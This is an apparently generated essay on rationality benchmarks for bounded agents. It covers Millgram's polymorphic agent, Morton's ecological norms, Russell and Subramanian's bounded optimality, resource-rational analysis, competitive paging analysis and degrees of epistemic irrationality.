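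The comparison with steam engines also suggests an objection. An engineer can understand what running at a steady speed is without knowing every kind of governor, because she can measure an engine's speed from outside. If an observer could identify a mission from outside too, the missing catalogue of governors wouldn't matter much, because we would still know what staying on the mission amounts to, though not how the agent does it. Zelig is a counterexample only if what fitting in means to him is part of his mission.

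### Out of reach or undefined?

Millgram models his argument on research into bounded rationality, the study of how people with limited time and mental capacity can decide well. He separates an older version of this research from a newer one, and the difference greatly affects what he can conclude.

In the older version, there is a correct procedure, but people lack the resources to follow it, so they satisfice. The perfect choice still exists, and they may fall short of it by a little or a lot.

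The corresponding claim about agency is that no human being could reshape herself to suit every environment. Zelig speaks French to Frenchmen, and in Germany he seems to speak a language he has never learned. Nobody can do this, but we understand what it would be to do it. Millgram thinks the argument from human limitations is straightforward and spends little time on it. Those limitations wouldn't make the ideal incoherent, and an ideal that nobody can reach might still be a useful benchmark.

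The newer research on heuristics doesn't assume that there is always a correct procedure. It treats a heuristic as a procedure that takes little effort and does well in some environments and badly in others, but isn't always a substitute for something better. According to Millgram, most people's preferences are too disorderly to give them a utility function, so they have no maximum to miss. Likewise, if nobody can say what it would be for an endlessly changing agent to stay on its mission, real agents have no definite standard to fall short of. Only the comparison with the newer research supports the charge that the ideal is incoherent. Zelig's talent for languages is an example of something out of reach, whereas his move to the kibbutz is supposed to be something we can't make sense of.

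Even so, the argument doesn't show that an ideally polymorphic agent is impossible. Millgram calls it "an exotic (im)possibility", but he never derives a contradiction from the idea. He says instead that the more we think about such an agent, the less we understand what we are thinking about. Smith did derive a contradiction in his argument against Hume, by describing a mother who would have to both believe and not believe that her son is honest.

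People can lack a coherent conception of something real. For a long time, nobody could explain coherently what it meant for a falling stone to have a speed at a single instant. Stones still had such speeds, and mathematicians eventually defined them. A philosopher might do the same for an agent whose architecture keeps changing. Millgram is more pessimistic. He suggests that we can't know what determination would look like in such an agent, because the means of control it would need are so varied and unforeseeable. This is a reason to expect our ignorance to last, but it isn't a proof of impossibility.

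His conclusion about method doesn't depend on such a proof. If we understand ordinary agents better than the ideal one, we can't explain ordinary agents by their distance from it. Our poor understanding of the ideal matters less if we only want to rank agents in a few environments where their missions are clear.

### Changes that people do manage

Millgram accepts that people change their architectures. A researcher explores a subject without knowing quite what she will find, whereas a middle manager probably watches a set of metrics and thinks up ways to move them. Millgram thinks that the two should decide what to do in very different ways, and that people nevertheless move between such roles, as when a researcher becomes a dean. He also allows that an agent can stay determined through a particular change, but he denies that we have a general account of how this works for arbitrary changes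 of architecture.

The dean isn't a clear example of determination, however. Her mission may have survived if she took the job to protect her laboratory from budget cuts, but if she took it because research had begun to bore her, she has probably exchanged one mission for another.

*Segmented Agency* is about exchanges of this kind. Millgram calls human beings "serial hyperspecializers" because they master one narrow social role, with its own standards and methods, and can later leave it for another. He thinks Bratman's theory works well within a role. According to Bratman, a person has long-term policies about what to count as a reason and how much weight to give it, much as a hiring committee might decide to give a lot of weight to an applicant's field and none to her rank. The same policies govern a person's choices for years, which gives that person's life a stable structure. But policies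 work only where circumstances are fairly predictable, so people can't rely on them when they have to leave a role for reasons they didn't foresee.

Millgram imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours when making decisions about his life, and to keep politics out of his career. His supervisor tells him not to take things so seriously and that times will get better. The rumours are about what is happening to Jews the authorities have arrested. If he followed his policies, he would stay. If he drops them and leaves the country, he isn't acting on any policy, and Bratman's theory doesn't explain how the decision can be fully his own. Yet Millgram thinks leaving would be one of the clearest cases of a man thinking for himself.

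He concludes that people live their lives in segments, each with roughly one spine of policies, and that no further policy joins one person's spines together. Boredom and frustration are among the signals that prompt people to move to the next segment. Someone who moves on may rightly discard her old goals and standards, and most of her memories, and still be the same person, much as a butterfly is the same animal as the caterpillar.

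This makes it less obvious that determination is always good. A professor who kept to his policies would have shown a lot of it. Millgram mentions a businessman in one of the Baltic states who passed up chances to emigrate before the Second World War, while his military contracts were going well. The businessman, who didn't survive the war, later compared himself to a monkey that can't get its fist out of a cage because it won't let go of a banana.

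One reply is that leaving would be the determined thing for the professor to do if his mission was to keep his family safe or to go on doing philosophy. Another is that determination means holding out against reasons one can deal with, and that a good agent gives way to reasons it can't. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the ideal agent harder to describe, because it would have to know in every environment when to persist and when to give way, even where all its rules for telling the difference are wrong.

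### Studying agents one kind at a time

Millgram wants something like old-fashioned botany and zoology instead of a theory of the ideal agent. Investigators would take one kind of bounded agent at a time and work out how it stays on track, what stops it from giving up, and which environments suit it. The agents they describe wouldn't have to fit existing theories of practical reasoning. One architecture he mentions that falls outside those theories is that of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which carry out instructions subject to constraints that nothing can override.

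He also expects different architectures to produce actions with different structures. His 2010 article *Pluralism about Action* surveys some of the variations. For example, a goal-driven agent's action has steps and a finish, as when the agent buys fish, cooks it and serves it. When someone acts on a policy of never lending money to relatives, each refusal is one case in a series with no natural end. A feedback-driven agent who is enjoying a conversation may carry on until it stops being enjoyable.

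This pluralism would be a problem for constitutivists, who try to derive standards from what all actions have in common. If Korsgaard, Velleman and Katsafanas have each described one kind of action accurately, they are like botanists who disagree because they have studied different plants. Constitutivists can reply that these kinds must have something in common if they are all actions. Millgram seems to agree up to a point, since he expects every kind of agent to have determination. But a botanist can know what plants have in common without knowing what a perfect plant would be. Lindeman's distinction between belonging to a kind and being a good member of it lets Millgram say what makes something an agent without saying what would make it an ideal one.

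He still needs some standard. An environment suits an agent when the agent does well there, and someone has to decide what doing well means.

### Morton's ecological norms

Morton applies a similar idea to the norms of deliberation, the rules by which people should think about what to do. She calls her approach an ecological theory, as in the title of her 2011 article, *Toward an Ecological Theory of the Norms of Practical Deliberation*. In a 2017 statement quoted in Sampson's *Do the Standards of Rationality Depend on Resource Context?* (2022), she holds that people should use the norms that let them reliably achieve their ends, given their cognitive capacities, in the contexts they regularly find themselves in.

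Sampson defends a rival principle, Ideal Rationality, which requires people to use the norms that they reasonably believe will best achieve their ends, given their cognitive capacities. The principle allows for limited minds and doesn't mention a perfect agent, so despite its name it isn't an ideal in Millgram's sense. The disagreement is about whether the right norms depend on how rich or poor someone's circumstances are.

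Morton's example is Herb, who borrows money at exorbitant interest month after month. He would prefer to be out of debt, and he knows he could get there by claiming a tax credit, giving up lattes and avoiding parking tickets. Sampson thinks Herb is irrational but may deserve little blame, since it is hard to think well under such pressure. Morton disagrees, because Herb's habit of focusing on the short term usually serves him well where he lives. *Deliberating in the world* (Koomen 2024) treats norms as fairly stable habits in the background of people's thinking. We should judge a habit by how well it serves someone overall, rather than by a single decision.

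The evidence for her view comes from experiments on scarcity, which Sampson summarises. Researchers tested 464 sugarcane farmers in 54 Indian villages before the harvest, when they were short of money, and again afterwards. Before the harvest, the farmers solved fewer visual puzzles and were slower and less accurate on a test of cognitive control, even after the researchers controlled for nutrition, stress and tiredness. In a video game, players with fewer shots used each one more efficiently, starting with the first. They also borrowed more shots from later rounds, and often lost the game as a result.

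The results show that scarcity affects how people think, but they only partly fit Morton's view. The farmers did worse on both tests, which looks more like an impairment than a change to norms that suit the season. The video game is better evidence for Morton's view, because scarcity improved one kind of thinking while making another worse. But Morton's principle concerns contexts that people are regularly in, and the players got better from their first shot, before they could have formed any habit. Sampson also suggests that players who saw that they couldn't win may have given up on winning and settled for doing well in the current round. Their ends would then have changed, and borrowing from later rounds could have been sensible.

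Sampson's other main objection is that Morton's argument requires it to be extremely difficult for people like Herb to switch to long-term thinking when it would serve them better. He says poor people do this all the time, since most of them don't take addictive drugs, sell drugs or shoplift, although each of these might benefit them in the short term. This isn't very strong evidence, because someone who has never stolen anything may be honest or afraid of the police, and may never have compared the short-term and long-term benefits of theft. Refraining from theft is also a different sort of task from filling in a tax form while worrying about the rent.

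### Can local standards define success?

Suppose Herb makes ten decisions about money in a month. Nine are about small emergencies, and the tenth is whether to fill in the tax form. The numbers below are invented.

| Way of thinking | Emergencies handled well | Form completed | Score if the form counts as 1 | Score if the form counts as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short-term | 8 | No | 8 | 8 |
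| Always long-term | 4 | Yes | 5 | 9 |
| Switching as needed | 8 | Yes | 9 | 13 |

Morton compares the two fixed habits, which is like looking for the best single architecture. Sampson compares Herb to someone who switches as needed, which is like looking for the perfect match. If Herb can't switch, the bottom row isn't available to him, which is why Morton and Sampson argue about how hard switching is.

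But the choice between the two fixed habits also depends on how much the form matters. If it matters only as much as one emergency, the short-term habit is better by 8 to 5. If it matters as much as five emergencies, the long-term habit is better by 9 to 8, and Herb has the wrong habit for his own neighbourhood. Morton's principle doesn't determine how much the form should count, because it takes Herb's ends as given. Herb would rather be out of debt than go on as he is, which suggests that the form should count for quite a lot.

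The advice that follows from Morton's principle also depends on how broadly we define his usual context. If the context is "being short of money", the tax form is a rare exception. If "deciding about taxes" is its own context, which he faces every year, then under her principle he should use whatever way of thinking works for tax forms. With contexts that narrow, her principle and Sampson's would lead to much the same advice.

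Thorstad (2026) observes that most environment-relative theories of rationality are externalist. Roughly, they hold that a way of thinking can be rational because it works in someone's environment, even if she can't tell that it does. He develops a less externalist version and applies it to people in poverty traps. An observer with good records could use an externalist standard to assess Herb's habit, but Herb could hardly use it as guidance.

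It is also not enough to say that a local standard requires only "good enough" results. Koomen complains that Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing, and Gerd Gigerenzer, who studies heuristics, both treat computational efficiency as an obvious mark of rationality without explaining why. A quick decision is valuable to someone who needs the time for something else. We have to know what she is trying to achieve to know how much accuracy she should give up for speed.

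So people can use a local standard to say whether an agent succeeds, provided they already know its ends or its mission, as they often do. We don't need an ideal agent to see that the woman in the failed state hasn't opened her pharmacy. The official who trades favours is harder to judge. She succeeds if her mission is to get housing permits to families who need them, but fails if it is to run an honest office. Her environment is the same in either case, so keeping to one environment doesn't tell us which mission to judge her by.

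Missions can also change gradually within a single role. Millgram describes a politician who serves his constituents for years by replacing his goals, and even his principles, as circumstances change. He also revises his idea of what serving them means. It can be as hard to say whether he is still on his mission as it is with Zelig. Unlike Zelig, though, the politician may keep the same architecture throughout, so whatever made his constituents matter to him can still be there.

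When people move between environments, there may be no common standard for judging them. Millgram gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who set out to survey and barter and ended up conquering an empire. He had strayed badly from his original instructions. Millgram doesn't treat this as a failure of agency, because he thinks explorers succeed partly because they are willing to adopt a new idea of success, whatever we think of what they then did. But if people can revise the standard afterwards, they can count many failures as successes.

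He suggests that people on the move should pay attention to signals such as interest, disappointment and boredom. These are useful, but he accepts that they can be wrong. An addict's feelings are an obvious example. A bored researcher who becomes a dean may have understood her boredom correctly, or she may just have needed a holiday. She can't tell which by the standards of either job.

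## The best program for a given machine and environment

Engineers usually know what they want a machine to do, so they seldom have to ask which goal to judge it by. Russell and Subramanian rely on this. They keep the idea of a best agent, but define it relative to the machine the agent runs on and the environments it will operate in.

### Two definitions

Their definitions separate what an agent does from how it does it. An agent function $f$ assigns an action to every possible sequence of percepts, meaning everything the agent has perceived so far. The action may be to do nothing, for instance while the agent is still thinking. A chess player's function would give her next move for every course a game could take, including every reading of the clock, but it would not specify how she chose the move.

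An environment $E$ consists of possible states, a starting state, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives in each state. Together $f$ and $E$ determine a whole history, and the performance measure gives this history a score, $V(f,E)$. If the agent may face any of a set $\mathbf{E}$ of environments, its value is the average score weighted by their probabilities $p(E)$. A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest value:

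$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_f V(f,\mathbf{E}), \qquad V(f,\mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E} p(E)\,V(f,E).$$

An ideal rational agent can respond only to what it has perceived, so it isn't omniscient, but it thinks instantly. A real chess program might take $10^{50}$ times too long to find the right move, and would lose on the clock.

A machine $M$ can run only a finite set of programs, $\mathcal{L}_M$. Each program $l$ produces one agent function when $M$ runs it, and $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ is the value of that function. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest value:

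$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Few of these programs play legal chess, but at least one, though nobody knows which, has the best expected results against a given group of grandmasters.

The statistician I. J. Good suggested that, for each decision, a rational agent should choose the deliberation that gives the best result after accounting for the time it takes. But finding that deliberation also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by comparing whole programs, because a program's score already includes the effects of all the time it spends thinking.

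The two definitions also separate two costs that the perfect match ignores:

$$V(l_{\text{opt}},M,\mathbf{E}) \;\le\; V(f_{\text{opt}},\mathbf{E}) \;\le\; \sum_{E} p(E)\,\max_f V(f,E).$$

The perfect match, on the right, has a separate best function for each environment. Suppose a cook moves to a new town. A perfectly matched cook would cook in the right way from the first evening. A perfectly rational cook might get a few dinners wrong before she had seen enough to know whether the town was stable. A bounded-optimal cook would also need time to think about what she had seen.

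### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has several rules for reading addresses, and the slower rules are more accurate. A rule's quality is the expected reward for acting on its answer. Suppose there are three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7.

If the machine has exactly 6 seconds for each letter, the best program is the 5-second rule, the most accurate one that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the score by 0.05, the 7-second rule is best, because it scores 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, compared with 0.25 and 0.1 for the others.

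Now suppose the next letter is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds, and a signal announces its arrival. The machine can run a quick rule first and then a slower one, and act on the best answer it has when the signal comes. If it runs the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule, it has an answer of quality 0.2 from 2 to 7 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after that. The value of this program is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

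The middle column of the table below uses Russell and Subramanian's numbers. The last column shows what would happen if the quickest rule had a quality of 0.4.

| Program | Quick rule has quality 0.2 | Quick rule has quality 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule only | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 5-second rule only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7-second rule only | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2-second rule, then 5-second rule | 0.25 | 0.35 |

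With the original numbers, the sequence only ties with the 5-second rule, because every rule gains 0.1 in quality per second. A sequence does better when the first few seconds of reading are the most useful, which is realistic for recognising handwriting.

Russell and Subramanian made this assumption when they simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks of different speeds. At six letters a minute, the rate at which both performed best, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network without extra computing power. Making the letters arrive more irregularly, with the same average gap between them, hardly affected the best sequence and increased its advantage over the best single network.

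The best program for one machine can include several procedures and switch between them. When a mail sorter changes procedure, the goal is still clear because the post office has already decided which bin each letter belongs in.

### Almost the best program

Bounded optimality in this strict sense is hard to work with because a slightly faster machine might have a different best program. A proof about one machine may therefore not apply to another. Computer scientists have a similar problem with algorithms and deal with it by ignoring constant factors. They care whether the time needed to sort $n$ items grows like $n \log n$ or like $n^2$, but not whether a programmer has saved a little time on each step.

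Russell and Subramanian relax their own standard in the same way. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every level of complexity $n$ above $n_0$,

$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E}).$$

Here $kM$ is a version of the machine that runs $k$ times faster, and $V^*$ is a program's lowest score in any environment of complexity $n$. On a machine $k$ times faster than its rival's, the program would do at least as well as any rival in the worst case. Ordinary optimal algorithms are a special case in which only correct answers have value and earlier ones have more.

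It can also be proved that one program meets this standard whatever the deadline is. The program is a chain that runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. Suppose a rival program gives its answer after $t$ seconds. The first deadline in the series that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$, and the deadlines up to and including it add up to less than $4t$. On a machine four times faster, the chain will therefore have an answer at least as good by time $t$. With the three original rules, the faster machine has an answer of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, whereas the 2-second and 5-second rules together take 7 seconds to reach 0.5 on the ordinary machine. To stop at the right point, the chain also needs either a signal that the deadline has come or a target for how good the answer should be.

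The result is impressive for such a simple construction, but a factor of four is still a lot to someone who can't buy a faster machine. In general the definition sets no limit on $k$, though Russell and Subramanian say they wouldn't be happy with an enormous one. The program they call universal is universal only with respect to timing. The ranking of the possible actions has to stay the same, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent whose circumstances change what is worth doing.

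### From machines to minds

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. In the 1970s and afterwards, experiments showed that people systematically violate the rules of logic, probability theory and expected utility. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, suggest that many of these apparent mistakes may be the best use of a limited brain. They look for the heuristic

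$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B}\Big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result}) \mid h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid h]\Big),$$

where $H_B$ is the set of heuristics that brain $B$ can carry out, $u$ is the value of the resulting decision or judgement, and the cost is that of the time and mental resources the person could have used for something else. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average weighted by probability. People don't have to solve this equation themselves, because evolution and learning have usually found a good heuristic for them already.

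The method has five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Make assumptions about which mental operations are available, what they cost and how much accuracy is worth.
3. Work out which procedure makes the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do in experiments.
5. Revise the assumptions where the predictions fail, then repeat the process or stop if the assumptions are realistic enough.

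Lieder and Griffiths discuss probability matching. Suppose the left of two buttons wins 70% of the time and the right one wins 30%. Always pressing the left button would win about 70 times in 100, but people tend to press each button about as often as it wins, which gives them only about 58 wins. Vul and colleagues explained this by supposing that a person imagines one outcome and presses the button that wins in it. Imagining more outcomes would improve her choices but leave less time for making them. According to Lieder and Griffiths, one imagined outcome is enough when pressing the button takes at most three times as long as imagining it. The theory predicts that people will think longer and favour the better button when more money is at stake, and experiments have found that they do.

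The success of this last prediction is good evidence for the theory. But the explanation works only if people have to imagine outcomes to choose. Someone who had noticed that the left button usually wins could press it every time without imagining anything, and would be faster and win more often. Probability matching is optimal only if we leave this simple habit out of $H_B$.

### Can costs make any behaviour optimal?

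Suppose a man checks his front door eleven times every night. If we assume that stopping after ten would take enormous mental effort, eleven checks may well be the best he can do. We can make any behaviour count as optimal this way, by assuming that the procedure a person uses takes no effort and that every alternative takes enough effort to outweigh anything it could gain.

In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs object that the theory doesn't restrict what can count as a constraint. Researchers who study decisions assume that time is scarce, those who study memory assume that storage is limited, and those who study language assume that speaking takes effort. Bates and his co-authors worry that this freedom leads to "just-so" explanations. They would prefer a single constraint everywhere, a limit on how much information a person can store or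 transmit.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers must either base their assumptions about constraints on evidence or test them afterwards. They also think constraints differ from one another, since being short of time isn't the same as having a small memory. In the original article they had already called the fifth step "a double-edged sword". They say researchers should ideally measure a person's capacities independently and, where that isn't possible, judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour it wasn't designed to explain.

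This rule is right, and it would exclude the explanation of the eleven checks unless there were other signs that the man finds it hard to stop. But Lieder and Griffiths admit that mental capacities are difficult to measure and that their models can be hard to refute. A better reason for confidence is that the method sometimes shows people falling short of its standard. In simple perceptual tasks, people gather more information than they should before deciding, even when the standard accounts for the value of their time. In a study of planning, people's choice of mental steps achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and matched the best strategy about 55% of the time. These results would be hard to explain if researchers could always make behaviour seem optimal by adjusting the costs. They show at least that some researchers don't do this.

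In his commentary, the philosopher Matteo Colombo asks how close people must come to the optimum before we call them rational, especially since Lieder and Griffiths expect people to use heuristics even for choosing their heuristics. No figure such as 86% can settle this. But as with Lindeman's leaky houses, we can rank performances without first agreeing on a threshold for rationality.

### Measuring failure against an optimal agent

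A recent paper on artificial intelligence also defines a bounded agent by comparison with an optimal one, but uses "bounded" in another sense. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that receive a goal and then choose actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of smaller goals, and its depth is the number of steps in the sequence. An agent with policy $\pi$ is bounded, with failure rate $\delta$ and maximum depth $n$, if for every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$

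$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi').$$

The left side is the agent's probability of achieving the goal, and the maximum on the right is the highest probability any policy could achieve. Their example is a maintenance robot that has to repair a machine or find an engineer. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. If the machine were so badly broken, and engineers so scarce, that the best policy would succeed only 10% of the time, the robot would have to succeed at least 9% of the time.

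Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent contains a model of its environment, meaning that one can work out from the agent's choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They give the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and see which way it chooses. Its choice indicates which way is more likely to succeed, and enough choices of this kind yield estimates of the probabilities. If the true probability of a transition is $P$, the error is at most

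$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If a transition happens half the time and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.11 when the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and within about 0.03 when it can handle goals of depth 501.

This result shows how useful an optimal agent can be as a benchmark. The theorem applies to agents of any design, even those with inconsistent preferences or far from optimal behavior. But the comparison is stricter than Russell and Subramanian's, because the agent's own machine may be unable to run the best policy. The theorem also assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. It therefore doesn't cover a society where a revolution can permanently abolish the nobility.

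### Does a relative optimum answer Millgram?

Bounded optimality avoids Millgram's main argument because it doesn't require any agent to succeed everywhere. In the table of cooks, if no cook could switch, bounded optimality would correspond to the best single architecture rather than the perfect match. It also gives Millgram's botanists a definition they need, since they could say that a kind of agent suits an environment if no other program its machine can run would do better there. Russell and Subramanian's approach falls between the older and newer versions of bounded rationality that Millgram contrasts, because it gives up the perfect choice but keeps a best program.

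But a best program requires a performance measure, and Millgram doubts that most people's preferences are orderly enough to provide one. The post office can decide how much worse it is to misdirect a letter than to reject it. A person's $u$ has to reflect what matters to her, and Lieder and Griffiths agree with two of their commentators that they need a more principled theory of how to choose it. They accept that someone's preferences can vary within minutes in ways that no adjustment of $u$ explains, but they hope that limited mental resources will explain some of this disorder, in which case people may have stable values that they apply imperfectly. If Millgram is right, people may not have stable values at all.

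Even the first step, describing the problem, can be difficult. In another commentary, the historians Henry Cowles and Jamie Kreiner describe donors in late antiquity and the early Middle Ages who spent their wealth on monasteries, shrines and perpetual lighting for churches. Some of their heirs thought this was a waste. But generosity to the poor, or to the clergy who looked after them, made members of the elite seem more deserving of power. We can't calculate the best way for a donor to spend his wealth until we know whether he wanted to provide for his heirs, save his soul or strengthen his position.

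Someone also has to specify the list of environments. Lieder and Griffiths allow for uncertainty by averaging over every environment that fits what is known, which would help a cook who doesn't know whether her town is stable. It wouldn't help much in circumstances that nobody has imagined yet, which are the ones that worry Millgram most.

Once the machine, the environments and the measure are fixed, a best program exists, because the machine can run only finitely many programs and each has a score. This argument doesn't cover AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. A best program is less certain to exist if the agent can change its own machine, as people do when they buy a calculator or learn to write.

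Russell and Subramanian mention a case closer to Millgram's polymorphic agent. A learning agent's program may be too small to settle into one best form, so the agent has to keep rewriting it as it becomes obsolete. This is a hard problem for an engineer but a clear one, because the measure of success stays the same while the program changes. If the agent also rewrote its own idea of success, and no designer had fixed one, we could no longer say which of its successive programs was the best.

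## The case for measuring agents by an ideal no one can reach

A benchmark doesn't have to be attainable, only defined well enough that we can work out how far short of it something falls. Research on computer memory, for example, scores the rules computers follow against a perfect rule that no computer can follow. Russell and Subramanian gave up perfect rationality because no engineer could build it, but that doesn't rule it out as a benchmark.

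### A rule that knows the future

A computer keeps most of its data in a large, slow memory and copies some of it into a small, fast one, the cache. The data come in equal-sized blocks called pages. If a program asks for a page that isn't in the cache, there is a miss, and the computer has to fetch the page from the slow memory. If the cache is full, the computer also has to discard a page to make room.

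One common rule, LRU, discards the least recently used page. Another, MIN, discards the page whose next use is furthest in the future. Suppose the cache holds three pages and starts empty, and a program uses pages 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Request | LRU | MIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miss | Miss |
| 2 | Miss | Miss |
| 3 | Miss | Miss |
| 4 | Miss, discards 1 | Miss, discards 3 |
| 1 | Miss, discards 2 | Hit |
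| 2 | Miss, discards 3 | Hit |
| 3 | Miss, discards 4 | Miss, discards 1 |
| 4 | Miss, discards 1 | Hit |
| Total misses | 8 | 5 |

Once the cache is full, LRU keeps discarding the page the program is about to request. MIN has 5 misses, and no rule could have fewer. A real system can't follow MIN, because MIN depends on future requests. But anyone with a record of the requests can later work out that exactly three of LRU's misses were avoidable.

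Sleator and Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Efficiency Of List Update and Paging Rules*, proved how far LRU can fall behind. If $F(s)$ is the number of misses on a sequence of requests $s$, and $n$ is the number of pages a cache holds, then for every sequence

$$F_{\text{LRU}}(s) \;\le\; \frac{n_{\text{LRU}}}{n_{\text{LRU}}-n_{\text{MIN}}+1}\,F_{\text{MIN}}(s) + n_{\text{MIN}}.$$

The last term allows for caches that start with different contents, and it disappears if both start empty. With three pages each, LRU can then have at most three times as many misses as MIN, and LRU can come close to this limit. If the program in the example kept repeating the same four pages for 300 requests, LRU would have 300 misses and MIN would have 102.

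No other rule that lacks foresight can guarantee a smaller factor. To prove this, Sleator and Tarjan in effect imagine an opponent who can see what is in the cache and chooses the requests. The opponent first requests a page that neither the real cache nor MIN's cache holds, so both miss. That page and the three MIN already held make four, but the real cache has room for only three. The opponent can therefore request one of the four that the real cache lacks, and then do so again. By then the real cache has missed three times in a row, while MIN has missed only once, because it is given the requests in advance and kept the pages for the last two. The opponent can repeat this indefinitely.

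The factor of three therefore comes from not knowing the future and isn't a flaw in LRU. The factor looks alarming for larger caches, reaching 1,000 when both caches hold 1,000 pages. But if LRU has 1,000 pages and MIN has only 500, the factor is just under 2, so an engineer can make up for much of the missing foresight by buying more memory.

Computer scientists call this method competitive analysis, and some people who build real systems criticize it. *Competitive paging with locality of reference* reports two of their complaints. The theory can't distinguish LRU from FIFO, a rule that discards whichever page has been in the cache longest, although the two perform quite differently in practice. It also makes LRU look much worse than it usually is. Ordinary programs don't behave like a malicious opponent, so these are good reasons not to choose a caching rule by its worst case. Engineers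 can still use MIN as a standard by running LRU, FIFO and MIN on a recording of real requests and counting the misses.

### What makes this ideal well defined

MIN has the same cache as a real rule, receives the same requests, and is judged by the same kind of miss. It differs only in the information it has. The program requests the same pages whichever rule runs the cache, so we can write down the sequence of requests without mentioning the rule. There are also only finitely many ways to run the cache. In the example, at most five requests force a choice between three pages, which gives at most $3^5 = 243$ possibilities. At least one of them must have the fewest misses, and a person could check them all in an afternoon.

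An ideally polymorphic agent would differ from real agents in much more than its knowledge. When Zelig joins the kibbutz, there is no count of misses from his previous life to carry over. MIN is therefore a good answer to people who reject ideals because no one can reach them, but it doesn't answer Millgram's main objection.

### Degrees of irrationality

Ideals of rational belief seem more clearly defined. Many philosophers describe a thinker's state of mind by her credences, or degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. A perfectly rational thinker's credences obey the laws of probability, so her credence that it will rain and her credence that it won't add up to exactly 1. She is also certain of every logical truth. Nobody meets this standard. Field (2021), reviewing a book on the subject, remarks that trying to be more rational would seem futile if rationality were both all or nothing and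 beyond our reach.

Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) argues that rationality comes in degrees. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (Daoust 2024) illustrates her approach with two people who know that something has a probability of 0.5. Anna's credence in it is 0.49 and Bob's is 0.1. Both have made a mistake, but Anna's squared distance from the correct credence is 0.0001 and Bob's is 0.16.

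Distance from the ideal matters only if being closer to it is better. Staffel argues that it is, because less irrational credences generally guide action better and are generally more accurate. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. She would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she is certain to lose 20p. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. We can also measure her inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between her credences and the truth, which counts as 1 for whatever happens and 0 for whatever doesn't.

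| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Certain loss | Inaccuracy if wet | Inaccuracy if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 20p | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 10p | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0p | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0p | 0.320 | 0.720 |

If she lowers both credences together, every step reduces her certain loss and makes her more accurate whatever the weather, so she benefits even before she reaches the third row. The last row is also perfectly coherent, but moving there would make her less accurate if the day turned out dry. The benefits therefore depend on which route she takes, and Staffel looks for measures of distance that reflect them.

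Another difficulty is that an ideal thinker can't always have the same information as the person being judged. Daoust, in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, points out that it is fair to compare someone only with an ideal counterpart who shares her information. You shouldn't fault her for a credence of 0.5 that a coin landed heads if her counterpart has seen the coin. Daoust imagines a participant in a well-known psychology experiment who judges that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the participant learns that she is bad at probability, she sensibly starts to rely on other people for such questions. An ideal counterpart couldn't know that she herself is bad at probability, because it would be false, so the participant has no ideal counterpart to compare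 herself with when she makes this decision.

This is a problem for a standard that compares states of mind. It wouldn't arise if we compared results, as we do with caches, because we can count the misses of MIN and LRU without MIN having any information about LRU's weaknesses. It is also only a small problem for Smith's version of the ideal, in which the counterpart gives advice, because an adviser can know that the person she is advising is bad at probability without being bad at it herself.

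### Why study perfection?

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), Jennifer Carr defends ideals without relying on measures of how far agents fall short of them. She answers three complaints: that philosophers who call everyone irrational have changed the word's meaning, that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and that norms everyone breaks can't distinguish a careful thinker from a conspiracy theorist.

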